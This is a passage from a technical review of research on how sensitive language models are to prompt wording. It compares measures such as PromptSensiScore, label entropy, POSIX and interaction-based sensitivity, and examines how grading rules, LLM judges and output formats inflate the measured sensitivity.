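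Someone who asks for code only once would still do better with GPT-4o, because its average accuracy is higher. The raw PSS matters more to a team that needs to know whether rewording a prompt will break something that worked before. Rewording would change the result on 15% of problems with GPT-4o and 7% with Llama3-70B.

A benchmark-wide measure could easily miss this difference. Hua and colleagues, for example, measure sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across templates. If no template were better overall and the changes were independent across problems, a PSS of 0.15 on 164 problems would correspond to a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points.

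Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures are of little use for choosing a model now. But they show that the more accurate of two models can also be the more sensitive to prompt wording.

### How closely does steadiness follow accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether such cases are common. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust to rewording on any task they master, and that researchers may not need to spend as much effort measuring robustness separately.

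Researchers gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations. These varied the wording, the worked examples and the temperature, and some added random text. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers were equivalent. Across model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

That is a strong relationship, but differences between the datasets probably account for much of it, since the tasks ranged from judging whether film reviews are positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Despite the close overall fit, models with similar accuracy on a single dataset can differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the accuracies of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were 1 point apart, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

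Other models with similar accuracy were also similarly robust. In a separate benchmark on reading tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43%, with robustness scores of 56% and 57%. Accuracy is a reasonable first guess at a model's robustness, but it isn't reliable enough to replace measuring robustness directly.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also argue that the relationship goes beyond the fact that a model with few errors has little room to vary. They calculate how often a model would be consistent by chance if each answer were right with a probability equal to its accuracy. On the film reviews, where models scored 95–97%, this baseline was 33–54%, while actual robustness was 81–94%.

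However, the baseline assumes that all questions are equally difficult for a model, which puts PSS close to its maximum. Any model whose errors cluster on the harder questions will have a lower PSS than the baseline. The result therefore shows that difficulty varies between questions, as expected, but doesn't establish that mastering a task brings any additional steadiness.

### Are larger models steadier?

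Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but the pattern is weak within the Qwen1.5 family. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) repeats that larger models are comparatively more robust, while *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites ProSA as showing that they are "not uniformly more robust", which fits the Qwen1.5 results better.

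Another reason for caution is that the ceiling on PSS falls as accuracy rises above 50%, and larger models are usually more accurate. If a small model has 60% accuracy and a large one 80%, and both are at half of their ceilings, the small model's PSS is 0.26 and the large one's is 0.17, even though the prompt accounts for the same share of the variation in both. Below 50% accuracy, the ceiling rises with accuracy, so a larger model that has begun to solve some difficult problems may look more sensitive than a small one that solves none.

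Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, provide better evidence that larger models are less sensitive to prompt changes. They compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity fell as size increased within a model series. Their measure is based on how words in the question jointly affect the probability of the right answer. It does not count right and wrong answers, so the ceiling on PSS does not apply to it. Their main tests used small changes such as different capitalization and separators, but the pattern also held for open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions.

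Size was only one of several influences, and no model family was consistently the least sensitive. Almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were generally more sensitive than models that use all of them, even when Qin and colleagues compared models with similar numbers of parameters in use. They suggest that a small change to the template may send the same question through different parts of the network. A large mixture-of-experts model could therefore be more sensitive than one would expect from its total size.

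Ma and colleagues found that stability did not improve steadily with model size. They rewrote each HumanEval problem 90 times, at three levels of intensity, for a total of 14,760 prompts. Then 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families wrote 16 programs for each prompt. On a stability scale from 0 to 1, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.646, higher than larger models. Some of its advantage may come from low accuracy, since a model that fails most problems has little room to get worse.

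ProSA also describes performance and stability as largely decoupled, which is a stronger conclusion than its data support. The rank correlation between the two was −0.433 (*p* = 0.122). With only 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to slightly above zero. The study therefore doesn't establish a relationship, but it doesn't rule one out either. Its clearest contribution on this point is a counterexample, a small model that was steadier than larger ones.

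These findings are compatible if larger models within a series are usually less sensitive on multiple-choice questions, but size is a poor guide to sensitivity across families or on programming tasks. Cao and colleagues found that the larger Llama-2 chat models varied no less than the smallest on open-ended requests, which is further evidence against a general rule that larger models are less sensitive.

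On some tasks, newer models are so accurate that changing the prompt can barely affect their scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on questions from the American law school admission test with no additional prompt, with an expert persona, and with a restricted answer format. The leading models scored 97–99% in all three conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scores in any two conditions were equivalent to within 2 points. The small models showed no significant differences either, but their results varied too much to establish equivalence.

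The study compares only overall scores, but at this level of accuracy few answers can switch between right and wrong. If a model scores 97% under two conditions, at most 6% of its answers can switch, and at 99% at most 2% can. This is useful to anyone who wants to rely on those models for that task, but it is weak evidence about how prompts would affect them on harder questions, where their answers have more room to vary.

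### Worked examples

Zhuo and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt reduces sensitivity, and Qin and colleagues confirm this with their own measure. For most of the models they tested, the first example produced the largest drop. They suggest that a single example makes the task clear enough that the model relies less on superficial features of the template.

An example also shows what form the answer should take, but only three of ProSA's 12 templates include an instruction to answer with a letter. An example that ends in a letter gives the other nine much the same information, which should bring the templates' results closer together. Some of the drop in PSS may therefore come from making the prompts more equivalent, rather than from a change in how the model handles equivalent prompts. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiment by using five templates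 that differ only in formatting, and they still find a substantial drop.

Worked examples do not remove the problem. Sclar et al. and Su et al. tested prompts that contained them and still found large differences in scores.

### Open-ended requests

Zhuo and colleagues also tested whether prompts matter when there is no single right answer. They used AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two sets of user requests on which an LLM judge compares a model's response with one from a reference model. They found that these evaluations are sensitive to the prompt too, particularly on complex tasks that require reasoning.

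Here PSS depends on the judge's ratings. Two very different responses add nothing to it if the judge rates them equally, which is reasonable when a request has many good answers. But if the judge is inconsistent, PSS can rise even when the responses are equally good. A high PSS on these benchmarks may therefore reflect the model's sensitivity, the judge's inconsistency or both.

The difference in sensitivity between task categories may partly reflect how evenly matched the model and the reference model are in each. A model that nearly always wins or nearly always loses will have a low PSS, while the prompt can change the verdict most often when the two are evenly matched. If simple requests tend to produce one-sided results and complex ones do not, complex requests will show more sensitivity for this reason alone. Comparing categories in which the model has similar win rates would help separate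 this effect from any special difficulty with reasoning.

### Confidence

ProSA also relates sensitivity to decoding confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the answer it produces. Zhuo and colleagues found that higher confidence goes with lower sensitivity. We would expect this if a small change in wording can more easily change an answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

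Given this finding, a company could use low confidence to pick out the questions worth trying in other wordings, since measuring confidence takes one answer per question and measuring sensitivity directly takes 12. This only identifies answers that might change, however. It can miss wrong answers, because a model can be confident and wrong in all 12 prompts, in which case PSS is zero.

It is less clear whether confidence is related to steadiness itself or only to accuracy. With right-or-wrong scoring, a question's sensitivity score depends only on how many of the 12 answers are right, and it is low when nearly all are right or nearly all are wrong. Models tend to be more confident about questions they can answer, and those questions have low sensitivity scores, which would be enough to produce the correlation. Questions that a model always gets wrong provide a better test. If the model is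 more confident on these than on questions it gets right with some prompts and wrong with others, then confidence is related to steadiness as well as to accuracy.

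## What do other measures detect that changes in correctness miss?

Because PSS counts only changes between right and wrong, it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. If the correct option is A and a model answers B, C and D under three prompts, PSS is zero, just as it would be if the model had answered B every time. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) criticizes accuracy-based measures for treating these two cases alike. Such measures also miss changes in the probability a model assigns to an answer when the answer stays the same.

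How much PSS misses depends partly on how many ways there are to be wrong. If each question has one right answer, the probability that two prompts lead to different answers is

P(different answers) = PSS + P(both wrong, but different).

On a yes-or-no question, the last term is zero because there is only one wrong answer. For a model with 95% accuracy, it is at most 0.05 because both answers are wrong at most 5% of the time. The term matters most on difficult questions with many possible answers.

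### Comparing labels

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) looks at classification tasks, where a model sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. Its first measure, sensitivity, reflects how much the model's label varies when the task description changes. Sensitivity doesn't require correct labels, so a developer can calculate it before anyone has labelled the data.

To calculate it, a researcher gives the model one text with many rewordings of the task description and records the label each time. If *p*ᶜ is the share of rewordings that lead to label *c*, and there are *C* possible labels, then

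sensitivity = −Σ *p*ᶜ ln *p*ᶜ / ln *C*.

The sum runs over the labels. In the formal definition, *p*ᶜ is the model's average probability for a label across the rewordings. When there is only one answer per rewording, the share of answers with that label is used instead. The top of the fraction is the entropy of the labels, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. Dividing by ln *C*, the largest possible entropy, puts the result between 0 and 1.

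With six classes and 30 rewordings, a text scores 0 if the label never changes, 0.39 if two labels come up 15 times each, and 1 if all six come up five times each. The same 15–15 split scores 1 with two classes and 0.26 with 14, so average sensitivities are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes.

Unlike PSS, this measure detects when a model switches between wrong answers. One task in the study was to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a description. Llama-3-70B did not choose the right class for "What does PhiBetaKappa mean?" under any of 30 rewordings, so PSS would be zero. But Errica and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.20, which means the model switched between wrong labels.

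Their second measure, consistency, compares two texts that belong to the same class. If *p*ᶜ and *q*ᶜ are the shares of label *c* for the two texts, then

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᶜ − *q*ᶜ|.

A pair of texts scores 1 if both get each label with the same frequency, and 0 if they never get the same label. The consistency for a class is the average score over all pairs of texts in it. This requires an answer key, because the researcher has to know which texts belong to the same class.

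Errica and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity combined with high consistency points to a problem with the prompt, since the same rewordings cause similar mistakes across a whole class. The formula for consistency doesn't quite support this reading. Suppose a model labels one text "Person" under rewordings 1–15 and "Entity" under rewordings 16–30, and does the reverse for another text of the same class. Both texts have a 15–15 split, so their consistency is 1, although no rewording gives them the same label. To check whether the same rewordings cause the same mistakes, a researcher would have to compare the labels one rewording at a time.

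The experiments tested four models (Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) on five datasets, using 30 versions of each task description at temperature 0. Low sensitivity did not imply high accuracy. When Llama-3 sorted texts by academic field, its sensitivity was only 0.04, but more than a third of its labels were wrong. Mixtral was more sensitive (0.22) when it classified questions, but it was right 74% of the time.

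Sensitivity and consistency were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07 across the settings where sensitivity was above 0.05. Two artificial cases show how consistency can be high whether sensitivity is high or low. A program that picks labels at random has high sensitivity and, with enough rewordings, high consistency too, because every text ends up with a similar mixture of labels. A program that always picks the same label has perfect consistency and zero sensitivity.

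### Using label changes to repair a prompt

Errica and colleagues also used their measures to find faults in prompts. Llama-3's labels varied most on ten questions that all asked for dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?", and whose intended class was "Number". After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining that questions about dates belong to that class, the number of correct labels for these questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300.

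The original instructions left unclear whether a date counts as a number, and people could reasonably disagree about it. Some of the measured sensitivity therefore came from an ambiguous task, not from the model reacting to trivial changes in wording, and the developer can fix the ambiguity without changing the model. But the test was limited because it used the same questions that had led to the extra sentence.

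Low sensitivity can hide errors. Llama-3 misclassified "What color is indigo?" under all 30 rewordings, so looking for unstable labels would be a poor way to find this mistake. Consistency was more useful here because the colour questions were labelled differently from most others in their class. After the researchers added a sentence about colours, the model classified this question correctly all 30 times.

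A developer needs only the model's text output to calculate either measure, which makes them practical for commercial models. The main drawback is having to run every text 30 times. The measures also apply only to classification, and poor rewordings can distort them. In one dataset, the original instructions asked the model whether or not one sentence follows from another. Several rewordings asked it to choose among three answers instead, splitting "doesn't follow" into contradiction and neutrality. A model could therefore change its label because the task had changed, even though the list of permitted classes elsewhere in the prompt stayed the same.

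One of the study's practical recommendations also relies on doubtful figures. It recommends detailed class descriptions for Mixtral on the CommitmentBank dataset because average sensitivity was just 0.013, but the reported standard deviation across texts is 0.188. A quantity between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.11, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong.

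### Comparing the probabilities of responses

POSIX, short for "prompt sensitivity index", works for free-form responses as well as labels. Chatterjee and colleagues start from the idea that if two prompts ask for the same thing, a model should be about as likely to give a particular response to one as to the other.

The calculation begins with one response *y*ⱼ to each prompt *x*ⱼ. The researcher then pairs that response with each of the other prompts and works out how probable the model would have been to produce it there. For a single question with *N* prompts, the score is

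ψ = [1/(*N*(*N* − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) |ln [P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)]|,

where *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in the response. The logarithm turns a ratio of probabilities into a difference, and the absolute value counts increases and decreases equally. Dividing by *L*ⱼ keeps long responses from scoring higher simply because they have more tokens. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. A value of 1.1 means that changing the prompt typically makes each token about three times more or less probable.

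Chatterjee and colleagues wanted the index to rise in four circumstances:

- when the prompts produce more distinct responses
- when the responses are spread more evenly, instead of one response dominating
- when the responses are less similar in meaning
- when the probability of a response varies even though the response itself doesn't change.

Their plots show that POSIX correlates with all four in the expected direction. The third link is indirect, however, because the formula doesn't compare meanings. If a model answers one prompt with "It's probably safe" and another with "There is little risk", each response may be improbable under the other prompt. POSIX will then be high, even though a user would learn much the same thing from both.

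One study tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU and on 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. Each prompt had 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 with paraphrases. On MMLU, changing the template had by far the largest effect, with sensitivity scores from 0.81 to 1.67. The scores for paraphrases were below 0.2 for all but one model. On the open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the eight models.

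The template scores on MMLU may partly reflect the form of the answers. The models generated five tokens for each question, although an answer letter usually takes one. If one template leads a model to write a letter and stop, and another leads it to repeat the chosen option, the probabilities of the remaining tokens will differ even when the choice is the same. Consistent with this, adding one worked example, which shows what an answer should look like, cut the template score of the Mistral-7B base model from 1.22 to 0.20. But the score of the instruction-tuned Mistral fell only from 1.46 to 1.39, so the form of the answers is unlikely to explain the scores fully.

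Training on varied templates also reduced sensitivity. Llama-2-7B scored 1.12 on template changes before any instruction tuning, and its chat version scored 0.81. Training the base model on FLAN, a collection with many multiple-choice questions in different templates, lowered its score to 0.23.

POSIX depends heavily on how confident a model is. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, and changing the prompt swaps the two probabilities. Each response then contributes ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. For a second model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same swap would contribute about 0.4. Both models changed their answer, but the first scores about 11 times as high. This may be reasonable if confident reversals are more worrying. But training that makes a model more confident could raise its POSIX without making it change its answers more often.

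The method requires knowing the probability a model gives to any chosen text under any prompt. Researchers can get this from open models, but many commercial services don't provide it. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 21 prompts, every question needs 21 responses, and each response is compared with the other 20 prompts, which makes 420 comparisons. For all of MMLU, that is almost 6 million comparisons for each type of edit.

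### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. Three models answer the same question under three prompts, and the correct answer is always A. The table gives each model's answers and the probability it assigned to each.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | B (0.32) | C (0.32) | D (0.32) |
| Y | A (0.95) | A (0.70) | A (0.45) |
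| Z | A (0.50) | A (0.50) | B (0.50) |

Under each prompt, Model X gives each of the two other wrong options a probability of 0.29 and the right answer 0.10. Model Z gives 0.45 to whichever of A and B it does not choose.

Only Model Z switches between right and wrong answers. Two of its three pairs of prompts lead to different verdicts, so its PSS is 0.67, while the other models score 0.

Model X produces three of the four possible labels equally often, so its label sensitivity is ln 3/ln 4 = 0.79. Model Y never changes its label and scores 0. Model Z splits 2–1 between two labels and scores 0.46.

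For the POSIX-style score, every comparison for Model X is between 0.32 and 0.29, which gives ln(0.32/0.29), or about 0.10. For Model Y, the three pairs of prompts give ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.31, ln(0.95/0.45) = 0.75 and ln(0.70/0.45) = 0.44, with an average of 0.50. For Model Z, comparing prompts 1 and 2 gives 0 because they have the same effect, and comparing either one with prompt 3 gives ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.11, so the average is 0.07.

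| Model | PSS | Label sensitivity | POSIX-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | **0.79** | 0.10 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | **0.50** |
| Z | **0.67** | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Each measure ranks a different model as the most sensitive, and each result is useful. Model X is nearly guessing, so small changes in probability can change its answer. PSS doesn't detect this, but someone who relies on Model X's labels would want to know. Model Z is the main concern if answers have to stay correct when users reword the question.

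Greedy decoding would reveal nothing wrong with Model Y, since its answer is always A. But with sampling at a temperature of 1, its chance of a correct answer would fall from 95% under the first prompt to 45% under the third. POSIX detects this weakness before it shows up in the greedy answers.

### Comparing the interactions between words

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models using a measure called interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS). An interaction is the effect that words have together beyond their separate effects. For example, "green hand" can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

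They score the model's output as *v* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of the right answer. They then hide, or mask, some of the words and calculate the score again. For two words, the interaction is

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither).

If the four scores are 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction is 1.7. For a larger set of words *S*, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for every subset *T*:

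*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*),

where |*S*| and |*T*| are the numbers of words in the sets. Qin and colleagues also extract interactions that take effect when at least one word in a set is present. They rescale all the interactions so that the strongest has size 1, and keep those larger than 0.1 under either of two templates. If a particular interaction is *I* with one template and *I*′ with the other, its contribution is

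|*I* − *I*′| / [(|*I*| + |*I*′|)/2].

IPS is the average of these contributions over the interactions, pairs of templates and questions, and ranges from 0 to 2. In one of the paper's examples, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" moves from 0.624 to 0.608, which contributes 0.03. Another interaction in the same question moves from 0.518 to −0.059, which contributes the maximum of 2.

An interaction that changes sign always contributes 2, however small its values. A move from 0.11 to −0.001 counts as much as one from 0.9 to −0.9. High scores are therefore hard to interpret, because they could come from large reversals or from weak interactions that happen to cross zero.

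Across the 50 models and five templates, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for the Mistral-7B base model. Even the lowest score is high, since an interaction that doubles or halves contributes only 0.67. In the questions Qin and colleagues examined individually, 60–80% of strong interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved even when the model's answer stayed the same. The models' ranking hardly depended on the cut-off for a strong interaction, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 across 16 cut-offs.

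Interactions always add up to a model's output score because the formula defines them that way, and they would do so even if the scores were random. Qin and colleagues treat this as evidence that interactions faithfully represent how the model reaches its answer. Better evidence is that the strongest 3–5% of interactions are enough to reproduce the output closely, which would be unlikely if the scores had no simple structure.

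They also found that interactions among many words were the least stable, and that larger size, instruction tuning and worked examples mainly stabilized interactions among few words. Noise could produce the same pattern, because an interaction among *k* words combines 2ᵏ scores. If changing the template shifted each score by a small, independent random amount, the interaction would vary √(2ᵏ) times as much as a single score, or 32 times as much for ten words. That variation would make any improvement hard to see in interactions among many words. The method for choosing interactions favours solutions with only a few strong ones, which may remove some of this noise.

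Like PSS, IPS cannot directly detect a switch from one wrong answer to another, because its score *v* depends only on the probability of the right answer. In the worked example, Model X gives the right answer, A, a probability of 0.10 under every prompt, so *v* for the full question stays the same even though the model's answer changes. The model's interactions might still change when words are masked.

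The method also takes a lot of computation, since the number of masked inputs doubles with each extra word. A short question about which animal does not lay eggs has 13 words, including the options, so it requires 8,192 inputs for each template, or 40,960 for all five. For longer questions, the researchers joined words into phrases and left common words unmasked. The method also requires the right answer and access to the model's internals. The masks are usually tokens reserved for padding or unknown text, which seldom appear in the middle of a sentence, so some of the instability might come from these unnatural inputs.

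### Do the measures agree?

Qin and colleagues compared IPS with output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer under all templates. Models with higher IPS tended to have lower output consistency, which suggests that the internal changes that IPS measures are related to changes that users see.

They found much less agreement between IPS and measures based on hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally before it produces a token. They compared the final hidden states under different prompts using cosine similarity, which reflects whether the states point in the same direction, and the distance between them. Across 15 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the instruction-tuned model was more stable in 14 pairs according to IPS, but in only 7 according to cosine similarity and 9 according to distance.

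Qin and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state measures are unreliable because they contradict each other and conflict with the accepted view that instruction tuning makes models more robust. The first reason is weak, since the two measures point the same way for 13 of the 15 pairs. The second assumes that the accepted view is correct, but the POSIX results are mixed. On MMLU, three of the four instruction-tuned models that Chatterjee and colleagues tested were less sensitive to template changes than their base models. With paraphrased open-ended requests, all four were more sensitive.

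Eight models have both POSIX and IPS scores, so the two rankings can be compared, although the Mistral versions may differ. The IPS scores come from the ARC science questions.

| Model | POSIX, templates (MMLU) | POSIX, paraphrases (Alpaca) | IPS, templates (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 | 0.25 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.05 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
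| Mistral-7B | 1.22 | 0.24 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 | 0.28 | 1.70 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 1.50 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

The rank correlation between the two template columns is 0.12. With eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence that the measures disagree. The questions and templates also differed, which could lower the correlation even if the measures agreed well.

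The two POSIX columns suggest that such differences matter a good deal. They report the same measure for the same eight models, but their rank correlation is −0.19. Llama-2-7B-chat is the least sensitive of the eight to template changes on multiple-choice questions and the most sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests. A developer who chose it for its low sensitivity on MMLU could find it unusually sensitive to how customers phrase their requests.

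## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the grading?

Rigid grading can create almost all of the variation in a model's benchmark score across prompt templates. It explains less of the variation in individual answers, many of which still switch between right and wrong when the template changes, even when people do the grading.

### Replacing rules with a judge

Hua and colleagues, who argue that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They compared conventional grading rules with an LLM judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decided only whether the two answers matched.

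On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with rule-based grading and 0.5 points with an LLM judge. Switching from the rules to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. With four models, swapping just two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that at least 60% of template pairs ranked the models identically.

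The paper gives a range of 0.17 alongside the standard deviation of 0.005, and one of these figures must be wrong. If 12 scores span 0.17, their standard deviation is at least about 0.035, the value when the other ten scores lie exactly halfway between the highest and lowest. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the paper probably left out a zero, although the record of the published version notes no correction.

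Using the judge also reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%. The higher average suggests that the rules had rejected many correct answers. For an early Mistral model, the deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. Hua and colleagues conclude that such variation has consistently been an artifact, but results from two older models are weak evidence for a claim about all the large gaps in earlier studies.

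### How correct answers lose marks

Scoring by token probability can record a different answer from the one the model would write. Suppose a model is about to reply "The best answer is C". It might give "The" a probability of 0.97 as the first token, "A" 0.012 and "C" 0.010. A grader that compares only the option letters will record A. A template that makes the model more likely to start with a letter could change the recorded answer without changing the written one.

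*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring often misrepresents the written answers of instruction-tuned models and is more sensitive to prompt format. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except with Mistral, where the two methods were about equally robust. Mistral's first-token choices matched its written answers, which suggests that the mismatch in other models causes much of the extra sensitivity of first-token scoring.

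Sclar and colleagues, however, found that formatting changes moved scores less often with probability scoring than with written answers. Their prompts contained worked examples, which may have taught the models to start their answers with one of the options.

Grading a written answer takes two steps. A program first extracts the answer from the text, usually with a regular expression (a search pattern), and then compares it with the reference. Either step can fail:

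- **Extraction.** One pattern printed in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) takes the first letter after "answer" and a space or colon, so it would read "The answer is C" as option I. The study uses such patterns only as a fallback, and has GPT-4o-mini extract the letter.
- **Spacing.** In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule worked on over 95% of outputs for most models but only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.
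- **Numbers.** *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a rule that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German writers put a full stop in "1.000" to mean one thousand, which this rule would turn into 1.
- **Wording.** Hua and colleagues' rule for questions about stories counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years".

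Their multiple-choice templates make extraction harder. Five of the 12 each prescribe a different wording for the reply, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and the other seven don't specify one. Four also number the options instead of using letters. An extraction pattern written for one template could easily miss correct answers to another.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how many points models lose to such errors. They asked 36 open models on 15 tasks to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared rule-based grades with those of an LLM judge, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. The table shows some of the differences, in percentage points.

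| Model and type of task | Error in measured accuracy | From extraction | From comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

On multiple-choice tasks, these errors lowered Qwen-3 32B by about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models. But this study used a single answer format, so the table shows only that grading errors can be large and uneven between models. Grading inflates measured sensitivity when the share of correct answers it misses changes with the template. A rule that missed the same correct answers under every template would lower a model's score without making the model look sensitive.

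### How much does unreadable output explain?

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how the share of answers that a grading program can extract changes with the prompt. Mehta gave four models 200 questions from each of seven tasks. Each question appeared in five "wrappers", templates that differ mainly in the form of answer they request. One asked for only the answer, and another asked for a JSON object, a standard format for passing data between programs. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 140,000 answers in total.

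Across the wrappers, the Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the spread in accuracy, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the spread in the share of readable answers. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Model | FSI (accuracy) | PSI (readable share) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

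Accuracy varied widely across prompts for models whose output the grader sometimes couldn't read, and barely changed for the one model whose output stayed nearly as readable from prompt to prompt. The clearest case is Phi-4, which began 85.3% of its outputs with a code fence (the marks that set off a block of code in a chat window) when the prompt requested JSON. The grader could read only 2.8% of these outputs and marked 0.7% correct.

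Mehta also fitted a regression that controls for differences between models, tasks and wrappers. A 10-point rise in the share of readable answers was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. This is roughly what we would expect, because the program marks every unreadable answer wrong. If 80% of readable answers are correct under every wrapper, making another 10% of all answers readable adds 8 points to accuracy.

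The regression shows that readability explains much of the difference in scores, but it doesn't show that the unreadable answers were correct. Only a quarter of Phi-4's few readable JSON answers were correct, though those few may not be typical. Grading the unreadable outputs with a judge would show how many correct answers the program missed.

The experiment also caused some of the unreadable output. It limited every response to 24 tokens, even when the wrapper asked for reasoning before a final answer. Many models would run out of tokens before reaching that answer.

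### When is the wrong format a real fault?

An answer that software can't read is a real failure if the prompt clearly requested a format and the user needs it. Phi-4's prompt prohibited markdown, which includes code fences. A developer whose software accepts only plain JSON would have found nearly all of Phi-4's answers useless, even if the content was correct, though someone reading them in a chat window would hardly notice the problem.

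Developers can sometimes prevent this failure without changing the model by using constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. Mehta recommends it where software depends on a strict format, but did not test how much it would reduce the spread.

Llama-3 70B's mathematics results also show a real fault in the model, which failed to use the requested format more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that it follows instructions poorly, not that it is bad at mathematics. Gemma-3 27B nearly always followed the format when answering questions about a passage, but it lost almost 29 points because the comparison rule penalized wordy answers, which is a fault in the grading.

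A benchmark that reports only accuracy counts answers the grader couldn't parse and answers with the wrong content together as errors. If it also reported the share of answers the grader could parse, and graded content with a method that accepts different formats, developers could tell whether a model needs better formatting or better answers.

### Answers that still change

Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers, which shows how much variation remains when the form of the answer matters less. The students gave 10,800 verdicts. After a majority vote, 73% of the questions across the six benchmarks had the same verdict under every template, compared with 52% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond alone.

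The verdict changes at least once on the remaining 27% of questions. With 12 templates, each of these questions has a PromptSensiScore (PSS) between 0.17 and 0.55. The overall PSS must therefore lie between about 0.05 and 0.15, so two randomly chosen templates would lead to different verdicts on 5–15% of questions. For GPQA-Diamond, the range is 8–26%.

Changes on this scale could occur even with a standard deviation as small as Gemma-2's 0.005. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, we would expect that deviation if two templates typically disagreed on 5% of questions and no template was better overall.

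Grading mistakes by the students could explain some of the changes. If each of a question's 12 verdicts had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 11% of otherwise stable questions would appear to change. Such mistakes are a particular concern for the questions about stories, where the students' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They probably don't explain most of the changes on GPQA-Diamond, where the students' majority verdicts agreed almost perfectly (0.98) with the LLM judge's.

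The artifact view holds up well for benchmark averages, especially on multiple-choice questions, but less well for individual users, who may get a right or wrong answer depending on how they word a difficult question.

### Are judges sensitive to their own prompts?

An LLM judge also receives a prompt, and rewording that prompt can change the verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this effect for 25 judges on 880 items. They gave each judge two wordings of the same instruction and repeated each wording unchanged. Subtracting a judge's agreement across repeats of the same wording from its agreement across the two wordings separates the effect of wording from random variation.

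| Judge's task | Loss of agreement from rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
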